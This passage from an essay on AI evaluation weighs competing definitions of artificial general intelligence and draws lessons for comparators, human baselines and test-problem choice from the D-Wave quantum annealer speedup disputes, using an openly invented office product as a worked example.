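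Nobody can measure learning efficiency over every task, so the evidence has come from puzzles. In Chollet's ARC benchmark, the test-taker sees a few grids of coloured squares change according to a hidden rule and applies the rule to a new grid. The Science News article *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* quotes the computer scientist Ben Recht, who objects that nothing about ARC is general and calls it "so specific and weird." Spending more money can also raise a score. OpenAI's o3 model improved greatly on earlier scores, but each puzzle cost about $30 in an efficient mode and could cost $3,000 in another. ARC Prize has since released an interactive version, ARC-AGI-3. A high score on any version is evidence of efficient learning only for that kind of puzzle, and only if the testers also report the cost and preparation.

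### Definitions based on work and law

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This is closer to what customers and governments want to know, but whether a system meets it depends on how "most" is measured. If desk jobs made up 45% of paid hours and 60% of wages, a system that outperformed people at every desk job and no manual job would meet the definition by wages but not by hours.

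Morris and colleagues add that some abilities associated with intelligence have no clear economic value. They also object to making deployment part of a definition. A system that audits well has that capability even if the law requires a human to sign the audit and no firm can use the system without one.

Profit is a simpler threshold for general capability, but a worse one. According to Kahn, The Information reported in 2024 that a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Anyone can check a profit figure, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has generated billions without being intelligent. A general system sold at cost would fail the test because it made no profit. Microsoft's rights as OpenAI's preferred partner would also end once AGI was declared, so OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration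 and Microsoft from a late one. Under a new agreement in October 2025, an independent expert panel has to verify any declaration. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asks how the panel will decide, which is a fair question because the panel's independence doesn't give it a criterion.

The EU's AI Act defines "general-purpose" models for a different reason, to decide which companies have legal duties such as documenting their models. These models must display "significant generality" and be able to perform a wide range of tasks competently. Under a rough test in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training compute is only loosely related to what a model can do, so the Commission's *General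 FAQ* allows exceptions in both directions. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes one from the guidelines, a model that exceeds the threshold but is not general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech.

Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that "significant generality" remains undefined, and the guidelines are not legally binding. The test also doesn't compare models with people. The compute threshold is typical of models with about a billion parameters, which is small, so a model can legally count as general-purpose and still be worse than most adults at nearly everything. A company that advertises its model as general may prefer to describe it to the regulator as narrow.

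### The argument that AGI has already arrived

In early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Johnson, who described the essay for the university, they start from what we expect of people, and no person is perfect or can do every cognitive task. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

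They then set out three tiers of evidence. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation, the second is expert work such as gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They don't require the third, since few humans reach it, and they judge that leading models have reached the first two.

They are right that humans should be able to meet a definition of human-level ability, and most people can't meet the median rule or reach the 100-point total. But their own standard is hard to fail once a model has some impressive successes. They answer the objection that models invent facts by pointing out that people have false memories. That comparison needs error rates, because someone who misremembers one fact in 50 can be trusted to keep accounts unsupervised, while a system that invents one in five can't.

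The novelist Robin Sloan also concludes that "generality has been achieved", because developers trained every earlier AI for a particular purpose, while language models can respond to a vast range of requests (quoted in Willison, 2026). In response to a similar argument from 2023, Morris and colleagues had already said that breadth has to come with performance.

The fullest reply was *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. They argue that the essay redefines AGI, which originally meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that benchmarks test narrow skills that developers can train for. Their best evidence is an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The models' final ratings often matched the people's, but a tester who looked only at the ratings would have missed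 a difference in confidence. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models stayed confident.

Other parts of the reply are weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite small economic gains from AI, but firms can be slow to adopt a capable system for legal or organisational reasons. They also play down AI's mathematical results as correct proofs of isolated problems, but AI systems have since settled far more important problems.

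Two other critics objected on grounds of mechanism. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, attacks functionalism, which he thinks the essay depends on. This theory of mind judges a machine by its behaviour. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that we can already explain what language models do, because we know they work by predicting the next piece of text. To establish AGI, he would want behaviour that a system's known mechanism cannot fully explain. No computer program could meet this standard, because everything a program does follows from its mechanism, and people might not meet it either if neuroscience were complete. His argument may bear on whether a machine understands anything, but a test that every program fails cannot distinguish general capability from narrow capability.

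### One profile, seven verdicts

Whether the GPT-5 profile shows general capability depends on the definition. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so the conclusions below do not apply to current systems.

| Definition | Is GPT-5 general? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | No | If 7 points out of 10 counts as competent, it passes four domains of ten |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | It scores 57 and needs 100 |
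| Burnell and colleagues | Probably not | A system that stores no new memories would fall below the median adult on memory |
| Chollet | Unknown | The profile records skills, without the practice each one took |
| OpenAI's charter | Unknown | None of the tests is a paid job |
| EU AI Act | Yes | It generates language and can do a wide range of tasks |
| *Nature* essay | Yes | It has breadth and expert-level results, and the essay does not require universal mastery |

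Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, similarly tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definitions. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, one family supported the claim and three did not. The claim could not be assessed under the fifth, which is based on economic value, without data on whether AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the grading alone and says that others still need to repeat it.

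More testing could fill in the two unknowns in the table, but it would not resolve the disagreement between Hendrycks and colleagues and the *Nature* essay. They could still reach opposite verdicts from the same numbers in the profile.

### When it is fair to move the goalposts

Critics of AI are sometimes right to abandon a test as soon as a machine passes it, though supporters of AI complain that they do this every time. People took skill at chess as a sign of intelligence until IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion. In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed a live version in 2014, though it lacked most human cognitive skills. Both tests were bad because a system could pass them without having the general ability they were supposed to indicate.

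Sceptics in the annealer dispute raised the bar fairly. Rønnow and colleagues had published the stricter grades of speedup in 2014, the year before Google's result, so nobody could accuse the sceptics of inventing them to deny Google a win.

Definitions of general capability can also become easier to meet. According to Science News, AGI at first meant a machine that could do anything a person can, including making coffee or fixing a car. When robotics lagged, many people in the field narrowed the definition to tasks at a computer, and more recently to economically valuable ones. There are decent reasons for leaving out physical skills, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave them out too. But a vendor whose system meets only the narrower definition should say so, and not claim to have met the older one.

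It is fair to change a test if someone can point to a fault in it that would have mattered whatever the score. Suppose a critic says in January that 80% on a certain set of tasks would show general capability, and in June a system scores 84%. An audit then finds that half the tasks were in the system's training material, and that the system scored 98% on those and 70% on the rest. The critic can reasonably demand new tasks and keep the 80% threshold. If the audit instead finds nothing wrong and the critic now asks for 95%, the only reason for the change is that the system passed. The critic is free to set 95% as a harder target, but should first admit that the system passed the old one.

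### Fix the definition before the result

Both sides can avoid most of this by publishing the definition and the threshold before anyone runs the test. AI developers have no agreed rule for doing so, and the proposal here is modelled on the annealer grades. The document should fill in the template's five blanks and state the lowest level allowed on any kind of task, which tools and workarounds count as part of the system, and which faults would void a result.

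Aguilera Briones would also have the document state who wrote the definition, what they stand to gain, who certifies the result and who may revise the threshold. A vendor can write a good definition, but the reader should know that the vendor wrote it. Morris and colleagues want testers to keep adding new tasks, which is compatible with a fixed threshold if the document also gives the rules for adding them.

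Clerion 3, the invented office product from earlier, must score at least 80% overall and 70% in every department. Testers give it 100 tasks from each of four departments, and reviewers accept 95 in accounting, 96 in legal, 98 in personnel and 55 in purchasing. The overall rate is 86%, but Clerion 3 fails because its 55% in purchasing is below the 70% floor by more than the margin of error of about 10 points. The vendor cannot then claim that only the average mattered, but it can test a new, narrower claim about accounting, legal and personnel work. If someone discovers that 30 of the purchasing tasks lacked the price lists that staff normally use, the testers should replace those tasks and run the new ones, whether Clerion 3 passed or failed.

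## Choose what to compare the system with

The two best-known speed figures for D-Wave's machines, 3,600 times and 100 million times, came from competent experiments, but both advantages disappeared when other people ran better classical methods on the same or similar problems. A vendor that publishes its definition and threshold in advance can still report an advantage that later disappears, if it compares its machine with a classical method that is easy to beat.

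### The 3,600 figure

McGeoch and Wang (2013), in *Experimental Evaluation of an Adiabatic Quantum System for Combinatorial Optimization*, compared a D-Wave Two with three programs on an ordinary computer. Their main test used 600 random problems that fitted the chip's layout, the largest with 439 variables. For each problem, they kept the best answer from 1,000 runs of the annealer, which together took 0.491 seconds including setup. Each program had up to 30 minutes on one processor core. CPLEX, the commercial package, did best of the three, but at the largest size it took about 3,600 times as long as the annealer to return comparable results.

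McGeoch and Wang called these results "snapshots" of particular programs on particular problems, and expected better solvers to be found. They reported that on a second kind of problem, D-Wave's hybrid software and two of the programs all found the best answers in about the same time. The BBC said only that the machine was "said to be up to 3,600 times faster than conventional computers". The Mathematical Optimization Society's *OPTIMA* (2015) reprinted that line two years later, in an issue with an article by Sanjeeb Dash and Jean-François Puget that criticized the figure in detail.

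Unlike the annealer, CPLEX proves that its answer is the best possible. It divides the possible arrangements into groups, calculates a limit on how good any arrangement in a group could be, and discards the groups that cannot beat the best answer found so far. It stops when no groups are left, which completes the proof. When Dash and Puget gave CPLEX the best answer at the start, it still took 22.8 seconds on average to finish the largest problems, compared with 25.6 seconds without that help, so nearly nine-tenths of its time went on the proof.

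Those times are already far below half an hour because Dash and Puget had also rewritten the problem. With variables that are 0 or 1, the energy contains products such as x₁x₂, which CPLEX handles badly here. They replaced each product with a new variable z and added four conditions: z ≤ x₁, z ≤ x₂, z ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 1 and z ≥ 0. These force z to be 1 if both x's are 1, and 0 otherwise. The problem is the same, but everything in it is now linear. Dash and Puget work for IBM, which sells CPLEX, so they had a reason to want a better result. But the trick is standard, and they tested it on the original problems, which D-Wave and McGeoch had given them.

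The annealer's 0.491 seconds looks very different beside each classical method they discuss:

| Classical method | Time on the largest problems | Compared with the annealer |
|---|---|---|
| CPLEX as first used, one core | 30 minutes | 3,600 times slower |
| CPLEX with the linear version, one core | 25.6 seconds on average | 52 times slower |
| A very simple local search, four cores | 0.25 seconds or less | 2 times faster |
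| Simulated annealing, eight cores | about 0.02 seconds | 25 times faster |
| A solver written by Alex Selby for this chip layout, one core | about 0.01 seconds | 49 times faster |

The last two times come from problems very similar to the original ones, and the processors differed. D-Wave also had a newer chip that was three to five times faster, which would put the annealer ahead of the simple local search but not the last two methods. The local search keeps flipping whichever spin lowers the energy most. When no single flip helps, it flips about 15 spins at random and starts again.

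Rønnow and colleagues found no such advantage. They attribute the difference to running optimised code on a full processor, where McGeoch and Wang had run generic code on one core. Aaronson called the CPLEX comparison "rigged", though he noted that McGeoch and Wang had also tried another heuristic, tabu search, and found a much smaller advantage over it.

Comparing an annealer with CPLEX can be reasonable. The physicist Matthias Troyer, a co-author of the Rønnow study, wrote in the same issue of *OPTIMA* that a scientist should compare a special-purpose device with special-purpose code, but that a practitioner may sensibly compare one commercial product with another. A firm that already pays for CPLEX wants to know whether an annealer would be faster. It should still use CPLEX properly, which cuts the annealer's advantage to about 50 times, and it should ask whether it needs proof that an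 answer is optimal. If it only needs a good answer, free software would have been faster than either product.

### The 100 million figure

Denchev and colleagues at Google avoided most of these mistakes. They compared the D-Wave 2X with simulated annealing, which does the same job. They tuned the algorithm's temperatures and run lengths for every problem size, and ran the classical side of the experiment on millions of processor cores for several days. But they had designed the problem so that simulated annealing would fail.

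Its building block is the pair of eight-spin clusters described earlier. All the couplings are +1, so coupled spins have lower energy when they agree. Fields of −1 hold the strong cluster's spins at −1, while weaker fields of +0.44 favour +1 in the other cluster. Four couplings join the two clusters. Together, these terms make the weak cluster's energy 0.96 lower when its spins are all −1, like the strong cluster's, than when they are all +1. But early in a run the weak cluster gets trapped with all its spins at +1.

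Simulated annealing flips one spin at a time, and each flipped spin is opposite to its neighbours until they flip too. Even on the easiest route out of the trap, the energy rises by 15.52 before it falls. At a simulated temperature of 1, the arrangement at the top of that climb is about 5.5 million times less likely than the trap. Raising the temperature makes the climb easier, but it also brings the probabilities of the right answer and the trap closer together. At a temperature of 10, the right answer (all −1) is only about 10% more likely than the trap (all +1).

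The time simulated annealing needs to cross a barrier grows as exp(ΔE/T), where ΔE is the barrier's height and T is the temperature. The time for quantum tunnelling grows as exp(αD), where D is the barrier's width, measured as the number of spins that must flip together, and α is a constant for the problem. A tall, narrow barrier is therefore the best case for a quantum annealer, and here D is only eight.

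The largest problems had 945 variables, or about 59 pairs. If each pair independently came out right 70% of the time, all 59 would be right in roughly one run in a billion. Simulated annealing needed about a billion runs on a typical problem of this size, which would take a single core about 110 days. The D-Wave 2X was 1.8 × 10⁸ times faster than that core.

Selby's method groups strongly connected spins and moves them together. As Aaronson explained in MIT News' *3Q* (2015), someone who knows that eight spins form a cluster can treat them as one variable with 256 settings and check them all. A single move then takes the weak cluster from the trap to the right arrangement without climbing the barrier. Selby wrote his solver in 2013, in response to McGeoch and Wang, so he could not have designed it to spoil Google's result. Denchev and colleagues acknowledged that methods of this kind solved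 most of their problems much faster than the D-Wave 2X, which is why they said they could not claim a quantum speedup.

The public announcement was also fairly careful. Neven (2015), in *When can Quantum Annealing win?*, gave the figure as a comparison with simulated annealing on a single core and said further down that other algorithms were faster. Some of the coverage kept these qualifications. Science News' *Google's quantum computer speeds up, but practical use is unclear* mentioned the catch immediately after the figure, and Johnston, in *Commercial quantum computer works, sort of*, listed the caveats for readers of Physics World. Physics Today's *Google says its D-Wave quantum computer works* (2015) mentioned both the kind of classical algorithm and that the problems were specially designed. But Aaronson wrote in *Google, D-Wave, and the case of the factor-10^8 speedup for WHAT?* that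 the popular version was a 100-million-fold speedup over standard chips. He did not blame the paper, which he thought explained its limits as clearly as anyone could ask. A speedup figure should always appear in the same sentence as what it was measured against, because people can easily repeat the figure alone.

### Is it fair to use a method built for the problem?

Neven defended simulated annealing as the right method to compare the annealer with. He argued that methods like Selby's work because each qubit on the chip connects to few others, and Google expected them to fail on future chips with denser connections. Simulated annealing is generic, and Neven's team had often found it the most competitive method for hard problems with little structure. In a comment that Aaronson summarised, Selby replied that simulated annealing usually needs a lot of tuning too. He also disputed Google's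 explanation of why his own method worked.

Mandrà and colleagues settled part of this by running both tailored and untailored methods on Google's problems. Their main untailored method keeps several copies of the problem at the same temperature. It compares two copies and marks every spin that differs between them. Connected marked spins form a cluster, and the program flips one such cluster in both copies. One copy's energy may rise, but the other's falls by the same amount, so the program can always accept the move. The program finds groups of spins itself, so the programmer doesn't have to specify that they come in groups of eight.

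To compare the methods, they described each one's running time for n variables as roughly

T ≈ 10^(a + b√n)

The constant a sets the overall level, and b sets how fast the time grows. A method whose b is lower by 0.05 gains a factor of ten on its rival between 400 and 1,600 variables. Judged by b, the annealer beat simulated annealing but lost even to the untailored methods, which used no knowledge of the problem. At the sizes Google tested, however, Mandrà and colleagues report overall times comparable to the machine's only for the tailored methods. The untailored methods' times grew more slowly than the annealer's but were not necessarily shorter at those sizes. They would also work less well on a densely connected chip, so Google's hope for future hardware was reasonable, though untested.

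Mandrà and colleagues thought it slightly unfair to compare the machine with tailored methods, because the developers of those methods know in advance what they have to beat. Aaronson had argued the opposite in 2013. D-Wave had spent about $100 million and hundreds of person-years on a machine for one problem, so he thought a professor and a few postdocs could surely spend a few months on the classical code. I think neither argument is right for every claim, because the fair comparison depends on what the company says. If it says its machine is the fastest way to solve a problem, any faster method refutes the claim, however specialised. If it says only that the machine is a promising general optimiser, the machine should be compared with the best general method, as Mandrà and colleagues proposed.

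### What each comparator rules out in AI

The meaning of an AI result also depends on what the system is compared with. The table lists six comparators, roughly from easiest to hardest to beat, though a specialist model can outdo experts at its one task.

| Comparator | What beating it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier model, with the same harness and budget | That the new version is no better | Both versions are narrow |
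| Guessing or brute-force search, with the same number of attempts | That luck or mere volume explains the score | The system recalled the answers or had special preparation |
| A small specialist model | That the best narrow program tried so far could get this score | The system is a better specialist |
| Typical people | That the system is below ordinary human level on these tasks | Professionals do much better |
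| Experts | That it is below professional level under the test's conditions | Experts do better with their usual tools |
| Experts with tools | That existing staff would do these tasks better | It fails at tasks outside the test |

Random guessing is worth including as a comparison because its best score rises with the number of runs. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, a guesser averages 25 correct answers. If someone makes 50 guessing runs and reports only the best, that score averages about 35. A vendor that reports its system's best score from 50 runs should therefore compare it with 35.

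The expert's tools matter more every year. An accountant in 2026 may well use an AI system at work, so a firm deciding whether to buy a new system should compare it with accountants using their current one. Knowing that the new system beats accountants who work by hand would not help the firm much with that decision.

### A tiny model on a test of general intelligence

AI developers often leave small specialist systems out of their comparisons, though these best show whether a test requires generality. Chollet meant his ARC puzzles to require generality. Each puzzle has its own hidden rule, so nobody should be able to prepare for a particular one.

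*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published in 2025. It has seven million parameters, less than 1% of the roughly one billion typical of models at the EU's threshold for "general-purpose". It starts with the puzzle, a first attempt at the answer and a block of working numbers. It updates the working numbers several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. It scored 45% on the original ARC-AGI-1 test and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

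An even smaller system, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters and is trained only on the puzzle it is solving. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes for each on a single graphics card.

These are good results, and the small models can solve some grid puzzles with rules that are new to them. But neither can read a sentence or draft an invoice, so a score of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 is not enough to show that a system has general capability. It also doesn't show that a large language model with the same score is narrow, since that model may be able to do many other tasks. Other tests are needed to show whether it can.

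ARC-AGI-2 separated the systems better. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on it, while the Tiny Recursive Model scored 8%. The top entry in that year's competition, which its makers had prepared specially for these puzzles, scored 24%. The gap between 31% and 24% is only approximate, because commercial models and competition entries are tested on different sets of puzzles. A tester who knew only the 8% score would have overestimated how much of Gemini's score required more than a specialist system. Narrow programs can improve as quickly as classical annealing software did, so a comparison with the best one tried so far needs a date.

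### How to measure people

In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines, which are human results used for comparison with a model's. They concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support claims such as "superhuman". Their recommendations cover whom to recruit and how many, and how to control and report participants' effort, including their pay, time and tools.

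The ARC figures show why it matters who was tested and how many people took part. Two people tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and scored 97% and 98%. Their scores prove that the puzzles are solvable, but they don't establish what the public would score. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues recruited members of the public and gave each puzzle to between two and ten of them. At least two people had solved each puzzle that remained after selection.

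This result answers the question Chollet and colleagues asked, whether untrained people can solve the puzzles, but it doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of solving any given puzzle. A panel of ten will then include at least two solvers on 99.8% of puzzles, although a typical member scores 60%. A model that scores 70% would do worse than the panel but better than most of its members. To compare a model with a typical person, we need the individual scores.

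Small samples also make the human average less certain. If people's scores typically vary by about 10 points around an average of 80%, testing five people gives a 95% margin of error of about 12 points, and testing 50 gives about 3. A model that scores 86% has clearly beaten the average if 50 people were tested, but not if only five were.

The time people are given can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose accountants get 71% of a set of tasks right when they have ten minutes for each, and 90% when they have an hour. A system that gets 80% right does better than the accountants with ten minutes and worse than those with an hour. Both comparisons are legitimate, but an advertisement should use the one that matches how accountants work. Pay can also affect the result, because a flat fee per task rewards people for rushing, while a bonus for correct answers rewards care. If the system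 can search the web and run code, the people should be able to as well. They should not have a chatbot unless the comparison is meant to include one. Testers who recruit online need to check for chatbot use, since some participants will paste the questions into a chatbot, and their scores will partly reflect its answers.

### A rule for choosing

The annealer cases suggest the following rule. It is an adaptation, and AI evaluators have not adopted it as a standard.

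The main comparator should match the wording of the claim. If the claim is "better than last year's model", evaluators should compare the system with last year's model. If it is "as good as your best people", they should compare it with the best people, using their tools. They should also include the strongest specialist that someone can find or build in reasonable time for the tasks on which the system does best. Every comparator should have a competent operator and as much tuning as the system had. Evaluators should name all the comparators before the test and report each result together with its comparator.

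The vendor of Clerion 3, the invented office product from earlier, reports that the product matches 92% of invoices to the right purchase orders and that temporary staff match 85%. A tester then spends two days writing a script that matches 94%. The vendor can no longer call Clerion 3 the best way to match invoices, and the 92% is now poor evidence of general capability, because a script written only for that task does better. But when the tester draws 100 tasks at random from everything the purchasing department does, Clerion 3 completes 81 and the script completes 12, which shows that Clerion 3 can do much more than match invoices.

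Some people will object that this standard is impossible to meet. With enough effort, someone can build a specialist for almost any task, so a general system might lose every comparison and never count as general. No human would pass either, since a general practitioner is worse at heart surgery than a heart surgeon.

The objection holds unless the claim is that the system matches the best specialists. Suppose there are 20 kinds of task and 20 specialist programs, each scoring 90 on its own kind and 5 on the rest. A general system that scores 75 on everything does worse than the specialist on every kind of task, but it averages 75 over the whole range, while each specialist averages about 9. For a claim of general capability, a fair comparison must be with something that is also tested on the whole range, as the untailored methods were in the annealer dispute.

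A sceptic might then put all 20 specialists in one package, with a program that sends each task to the right one. That package would average 90, and a customer with only those 20 kinds of task should buy it. To test whether the package is as general as the system that scored 75, the tester can add five kinds of task that belong to the declared population but that nobody has built a specialist for. If the package scores 5 on them and the general system stays near 75, the package is still a collection of narrow programs.

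## Check how the test problems were chosen

A different choice of those five extra kinds of task could reverse the verdict. Testers of D-Wave's machines had this trouble from the beginning. Some of their test problems were so easy that an advantage could hardly have shown up, and others had a structure that made the annealer look better than it was.

### Random problems that were too easy

The early speed tests used random spin glasses laid out on the chip's wiring, a pattern called Chimera. The qubits sit in cells of eight, and each one connects to four others in its cell and at most two outside it. Katzgraber, Hamze and Andrist (2014) argued in *Glassy Chimeras Could Be Blind to Quantum Speedup* that such problems might hide a quantum advantage. Hamze worked for D-Wave at the time.

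They simulated these spin glasses at a range of temperatures to find where the spins freeze into a disordered pattern. On Chimera, this happens only at absolute zero. Each cell behaves much like one large spin on a flat grid, and the energy barriers between arrangements seem to stay limited in height as the problem grows. Simulated annealing can climb barriers like that, so a quantum annealer gains little by tunnelling through them. In a three-dimensional grid, the spins freeze well above absolute zero, the barriers keep growing, and simulated annealing gets stuck. A random problem on Chimera is probably not very hard, though the worst cases still are.

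Couplings of plus or minus one made the problems even easier. If a spin's neighbours pull equally in both directions, it can point either way without changing the energy, and ten such spins can multiply the number of ground states by 1,024. In the earlier three-spin example, six of the eight arrangements are ground states, so a random guess is right 75% of the time. In *Seeking Quantum Speedup through Spin Glasses*, Katzgraber, Hamze and colleagues (2015) compared this to playing golf on a green with ten million holes. They chose coupling strengths that seldom cancel and looked for instances with only one ground state. The best classical programs still beat the D-Wave Two on these harder problems, though it showed signs of doing better than simulated annealing on some of them.

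So the 2014 finding of no speedup was weaker evidence against annealers than many sceptics thought. Rønnow and colleagues wrote in the same paper that one benchmark could not rule out a speedup on other classes of problem.

The AI counterpart is a saturated benchmark, one on which nearly every good system scores close to the maximum. If two systems score 97% and 98% on 200 questions, they differ by only two questions, and one of them could still be far better at harder work. The test is too easy to support a vendor who may cite the 98% as proof of general capability, or a sceptic who may cite the one-point gap as proof that progress has stopped.

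### Problems that suit the machine

Testers had a decent reason to use problems that matched the chip's own wiring. A problem with a different shape needs chains of qubits, as the classroom problem did, and these chains use up the chip quickly. Katzgraber, Hamze and Andrist estimated that 2,048 qubits could hold a three-dimensional problem of only 125 spins, or about 16 qubits per spin. Testers therefore had to choose between large problems that were too easy and harder ones that were too small to show how running time grows. In 2015, Katzgraber and colleagues stayed with native problems, which fit the wiring directly, and tried to make them harder.

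That makes sense for physicists studying the device. A customer, though, has to pay for the translation.

For a language model, a native task is one in the form its developers trained it on, such as a short question that includes every relevant fact. Suppose testers rewrite 100 purchasing problems as tidy questions, and a system solves 90. When they give it the same problems in their original form, as email threads with attachments, it solves 60. The rewriting accounts for the 30-point difference. A firm using the system can pay someone to rewrite its problems this way or accept the lower rate.

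Testers can also make the opposite mistake. If they give a photograph of a spreadsheet to a system that reads images badly, its failure is weak evidence that it can't do accounting. Testers can avoid a dispute over which format is fair by reporting the system's scores on both the photograph and the original spreadsheet.

### Planted problems

As problems grow, finding the true ground state becomes too expensive, and then nobody can mark the annealer's answers. One solution is to choose the answer first and build the problem around it. Hen, Job and colleagues (2015), in *Probing for quantum speedup in spin glass problems with planted solutions*, did so in four steps:

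1. Choose a random arrangement of spins. This is the planted answer.
2. Draw random closed loops along the chip's wiring.
3. In each loop, set every coupling so that the planted answer satisfies it, then reverse one coupling.
4. Add all the loops together.

Spins change sign an even number of times around any closed loop, so with one coupling reversed, no arrangement can satisfy every coupling in the loop. The planted answer violates only one, which is the best possible. In a loop of eight couplings of strength one, seven contribute −1 to the energy and one contributes +1, for a total of −6. Since the planted answer is the best for each loop, it is also the best for all of them together. With 86 such loops, the lowest energy can be calculated without a search as 86 × −6 = −516.

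The difficulty depends on the ratio of loops to spins. When there are few loops, they rarely overlap, and each is an easy problem by itself. When there are many, their reversed couplings tend to cancel out. The hardest problems lie in between, at a ratio of about 0.17, or roughly 86 loops on the 503-qubit D-Wave Two.

Hen and colleagues compared the annealer with simulated annealing, simulated quantum annealing, the compass-needle model and Selby's solver. They found no speedup at the hardest settings. At ratios of 0.4 and above, where the problems are easier, the annealer's time grew more slowly with problem size than even Selby's solver's did. They said only that a speedup was possible there, because the annealer's shortest run was too long for small problems, which can create a false trend.

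An advocate who tested only at 0.4 and a critic who tested only at 0.17 could therefore have published opposite conclusions from honest measurements. Planting also didn't guarantee a demanding test, since Katzgraber and colleagues found in 2015 that some planted problems were easier than plain random ones. Later methods gave testers more control. *Computational hardness of spin-glass problems with tile-planted solutions* (Perera, Hamze and colleagues, 2019) reported that difficulty could be adjusted over a wide range. But no difficulty setting is the natural one, and a customer's problems may not resemble the test problems at any setting.

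AI developers also use planted problems, in the form of synthetic tasks. For example, a program generates scheduling puzzles with known answers, and the developer chooses how many constraints they have. Suppose two systems both solve 98% of puzzles with four constraints and 3% of those with 30, but at 12 constraints one solves 80% and the other 55%. If a vendor publishes only the 12-constraint result, the difference is real, but readers will probably think it's larger and more general than it is. The vendor should publish all three results and say how many constraints real schedules have. The 12-constraint result is the one that matters if real schedules usually have about that many.

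### Crafted problems with a shortcut

In 2017, D-Wave's researchers tested the new 2000Q on problems they had designed to be difficult for common classical methods. They coupled the eight qubits in each cell so strongly that the cell acted as one spin, and planted loops on the resulting grid of up to 16 by 16 cells. Many classical programs performed poorly on these problems.

Mandrà, Katzgraber and Thomas (2017), in *The pitfalls of planar spin-glass benchmarks*, noticed that this grid is planar, which means it can be drawn on paper without any connections crossing. For planar problems with no local fields, an exact method has existed for decades. Some squares of the grid have couplings that no arrangement can satisfy all at once. The unsatisfied couplings form paths that join these squares in pairs, or lead from one to the edge of the grid. Finding the set of paths that adds the least energy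 gives the ground state. The method, minimum-weight perfect matching, takes polynomial time, so its running time grows only as a power of the problem's size, while the annealer's grew exponentially.

The annealer was still very fast at the sizes that fitted on the chip. But Mandrà and colleagues projected that matching would be about 1,000 times faster than the annealer on a chip with twice as many cells. They used raw data D-Wave had shared with them. They also wrote that Google's paired-cluster problems could be solved in polynomial time.

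Matching depends on knowing that each cell acts as one spin, and Mandrà and colleagues expected some readers to call that cheating. They replied that a program could find the cells by itself, also in polynomial time, although it would no longer guarantee the exact solution. This is a good reply to claims of a speedup of many orders of magnitude, but it matters less to whether the machine can cross energy barriers, which it plainly did.

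Shortcuts in AI tests tend to be more mundane. A test might have 200 contracts, half of them containing an error. If the test's makers inserted the errors in March and hadn't changed the other files since January, a script that reads only the file dates would get every contract right. A high score isn't evidence of legal skill until someone removes the dates.

One easy way to check for shortcuts is to withhold information that a solver should need. On a test with four options per question, a system that sees the options without the questions should score about 25%. If it scores 45%, some answers can be guessed from the wording of the options. But a shortcut can exist without the system using it. To find out in the contract test, the tester can give every file the same date and run the system again. A fall from 95% to 93% would suggest that the system had been reading the contracts, while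 a fall to 52% would suggest that it had been relying on the dates.

### What a crafted problem can prove

Despite these failures, Mandrà and Katzgraber (2018) showed in *A deceptive step towards quantum speedup detection* that crafted problems can be a fair test. The two physicists had helped refute the earlier speedup claims, but here they built problems on which the annealer won.

They started with D-Wave's loop problems and multiplied the couplings between cells by a factor λ. When λ is near 1, each cell acts as a single spin and the problem is planar. When λ is very large, long chains of qubits running across the chip act as single spins, which a classical program can also exploit. Around λ = 7, neither simplification works. There the 2000Q was about 100 times faster than the two best classical heuristics for its wiring, and it was consistently faster on individual instances. Its running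 time grew with problem size at about the same rate as theirs, so its advantage was a constant factor. That factor was much smaller once they included the time to set up and read out each run.

Choosing λ = 7 was fair for testing whether annealers are faster on some problems, but it would be rigging if the claim were that they are generally faster. Rønnow and colleagues distinguish between whether a device is better on almost all problems, which matters to an optimiser, and whether it is better on some, which may be enough for a physicist. One well-checked class of problems answers the second question. It also helps explain where the advantage comes from, since the advantage appears only where the known simplifications fail.

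*About FrontierMath* (2026), by the AI research group Epoch AI, treats AI's recent mathematical discoveries in the same way. It says these results "function as an existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. Showing that AI can do this doesn't require a random sample.

The same reasoning applies to failures. If a critic tries 10,000 questions and publishes the 50 that a model got wrong, those 50 prove that the model has weaknesses and may show what they have in common. They don't show that the model is unreliable in general, because it failed only 0.5% of the questions. Critics who collect embarrassing answers should say how many ordinary ones they left out.

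### Benchmarks, contamination and faulty marking

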